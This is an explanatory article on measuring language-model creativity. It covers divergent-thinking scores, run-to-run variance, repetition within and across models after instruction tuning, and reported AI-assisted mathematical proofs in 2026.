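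Newer models score higher than older ones. Schapiro and colleagues use a mean of 78.4 and a standard deviation of 6.4 for people's scores. If those scores follow a normal curve, the top half of people average about 83.5 and the top tenth about 89.6. The best models in their data, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, average 91.7 and 91.2, both above the estimated average for the top tenth of people.

The comparison is rough because the same model can score differently in different studies. GPT-4o averaged 84.5 in Schapiro and colleagues' study but 77.3 in Haase, Hanel and Pokutta's *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*. Schapiro and colleagues used temperatures of 1 to 2, and higher temperatures make a model's choice of words more random. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta used the developers' default settings. The seven-point difference is larger than the gap between the average person's score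 and the average for the top half of people.

This also weakens the evidence that scores have peaked. Haase and colleagues tested 14 models in early 2025 and found no improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. On the DAT, GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 had in 2023, when Hubert and colleagues recorded an average of 84.6. But GPT-4o matched that score under Schapiro and colleagues' settings. On the Alternate Uses Task, average originality rose from 3.22 to 3.67. The rise was not quite statistically significant (p = .059), but the comparison used only five objects, so the result is weak evidence that originality had not changed.

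Increasing a model's size seems to improve its scores less as models get larger. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports DAT scores for 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model ten times larger scored about 1.5 points higher on average, but the gains shrank towards the top of the range. Film synopses showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4's high score suggests that developers can still raise scores, through size or other means.

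Haase and colleagues also found that every model beat the average person on the Alternate Uses Task, but only 3 of 1,061 responses (0.28 percent) reached the top 10 percent of human scores. A model's best and worst responses differed by only about 25 percentile points. Single ideas would vary more, so each "response" was probably the average for a whole list of uses. An average over dozens of ideas rarely reaches an extreme, so the figure does not show that only one idea in 350 was excellent.

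The choice of task can reverse the result. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), which introduced the Kombine benchmark, reports that people scored below every model at connecting ideas. People made a valid factual association 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 59.0 percent for models. Models tended to link people and places through facts such as who wrote what, so broad factual knowledge helped them. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* found that the leading models did about as well as ordinary people on PACE-style chains of free association, which depend less on facts.

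### How much one model varies

A model's score on a single run can be misleading. In Haase and colleagues' study, DAT results ranged from below the 1st percentile of people to above the 99th. GPT-4.5 averaged about the 75th percentile over 100 runs, with a standard deviation of 13, and scored below the average person in six of them.

With that much variation, the score from a single run would typically differ from the model's long-run average by 13 percentile points. Averaging eight runs would reduce the typical error to about 5 points, and averaging 100 runs would reduce it to just over 1. A researcher who ran two similar models once each could easily rank them in the wrong order.

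The wording of the request also affects scores. Models averaged the 60th percentile when the request named the DAT and the 53rd when it did not. Naming the test improved some models' scores a great deal and lowered one model's, so the ranking of models can depend on a detail that a person taking the test might barely notice.

### A rare idea that every copy of a model gives

A model's ideas may hardly change from run to run, even though its scores vary. Suppose 1 person in 100 thinks of drying herbs on the frame of an old umbrella, and a model suggests it in 60 of 100 runs. If the idea isn't on the publisher's list of common answers, the model earns an originality point each time.

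One person who asks the model once will probably get an idea that few of their friends would have had. But if ten design teams each ask the model separately, on average six will get the herb rack, and there is a 99.8 percent chance that at least two will. If ten people worked alone without the model, the chance that at least two would think of it is about 0.4 percent.

On the DAT, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found the word "ocean" in more than 90 percent of GPT-4-turbo's lists, while people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of theirs. Schapiro and colleagues collected 400 words from each model at each temperature, over 40 runs. The table shows three models at a temperature of 1.

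| Model | DAT rank among 55 | Most common word | Different words out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | "quasar", in 39 of 40 lists | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | "justice", in 40 of 40 lists | 131 |
| Command R+ | 14 | "galaxy", in 7 of 40 lists | 351 |

Raising the temperature to 2 hardly changed GPT-5.4's answers, and at that setting it used "quasar" in every list. The DAT does not measure this repetition, because it scores each list separately. A model could give the same ten well-chosen words every time and keep its high score, which helps explain why DAT scores did not predict variety. The Torrance Tests have the same limitation, since the scorer marks one booklet at a time.

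A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and some of the sameness comes from this further training, even though it can raise a creativity score. Schapiro and colleagues compared five models before and after this training. The models' average DAT score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words in 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Mistral 7B, a small model, went from 351 different words to 15 and afterward put "apple" in every list, yet its score rose by four points.

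Switching to another company's model may not add much variety to the answers. *We're Different, We're the Same* reports that models individually match or outperform people, but answers from different models are much more alike than answers from different people. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), Patel, Crossman and colleagues tracked this similarity across 68 models that 12 providers released between March 2023 and July 2026. They asked each model for uses for ten everyday objects and measured the distance in meaning between answers from different providers, where 0 means the same. The average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest.

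The researchers also gave the models 100 requests like those ordinary users make. On these requests, the distance fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that no single company was responsible, they repeated both analyses 1,000 times using different models to represent each provider, and the distance fell every time.

Format may explain part of the larger decline. Patel and colleagues treated each list of uses as one text, so lists that became longer or more uniform in layout could look more alike even if their ideas did not become more similar. They say that response length still needs to be checked. Comparing the lists idea by idea would show whether those from newer models really share more ideas.

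*IDEAFix* (2026) reports that some prompts made models' individual ideas more novel, but that the ideas still came from a shared range that leaned strongly towards digital technology. People who use the models can also end up with a narrower range of ideas. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser that Patel and colleagues describe, readers judged stories written with AI-generated ideas to be more creative than unaided ones, but the AI-assisted stories were also more similar to one another.

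### What a proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds

By late 2026, AI had contributed to major results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as he is quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

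Earlier that month a startup, Physical Superintelligence, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Its AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

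These proofs are new to everyone, correct and important, so they meet the usual definition of a creative product far better than a list of uses for a tin can does. They also show that models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They don't show how much of the creativity in the Riemann proof came from Claude and how much from Alpöge. Mark Runco could accept both proofs and still deny that a model creates the way a person does.

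The proofs do not confirm GPT-4's result on the Torrance Tests. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile for fluency and originality in 2023 but proved nothing of the kind. If the model behind the Riemann proof took the verbal test under the same conditions, it could not rank higher, because the 99th percentile is the highest rank. The score therefore cannot explain why newer models have achieved so much more.

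Proving a theorem also takes work that the Torrance Tests leave out, such as checking guesses and repairing ideas that nearly succeed. Lean, a proof checker, makes this easier for a model because it rejects every faulty step, so the model can try many ideas and keep the few that work. The unusual uses activity has no such check, so a model might be excellent at one task and mediocre at the other.

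Famous successes are a biased sample, because the public hears about a proof that works and rarely about the runs that led nowhere. Torrance's follow-ups had gaps, but they included people who had achieved little, and researchers can't calculate a correlation without such people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .4 between models' Torrance scores and their achievements, researchers would need about 47 unrelated models, including plenty of unsuccessful ones. They would also have to control for general ability, since a model that can prove a major theorem is likely to be better at most things.

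Giving everyone the same answer is much less of a problem in mathematics than in brainstorming. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valuable if every copy of Claude found the same one, because one proof is enough. But ten design teams that ask Claude for a new product need ten different ideas.
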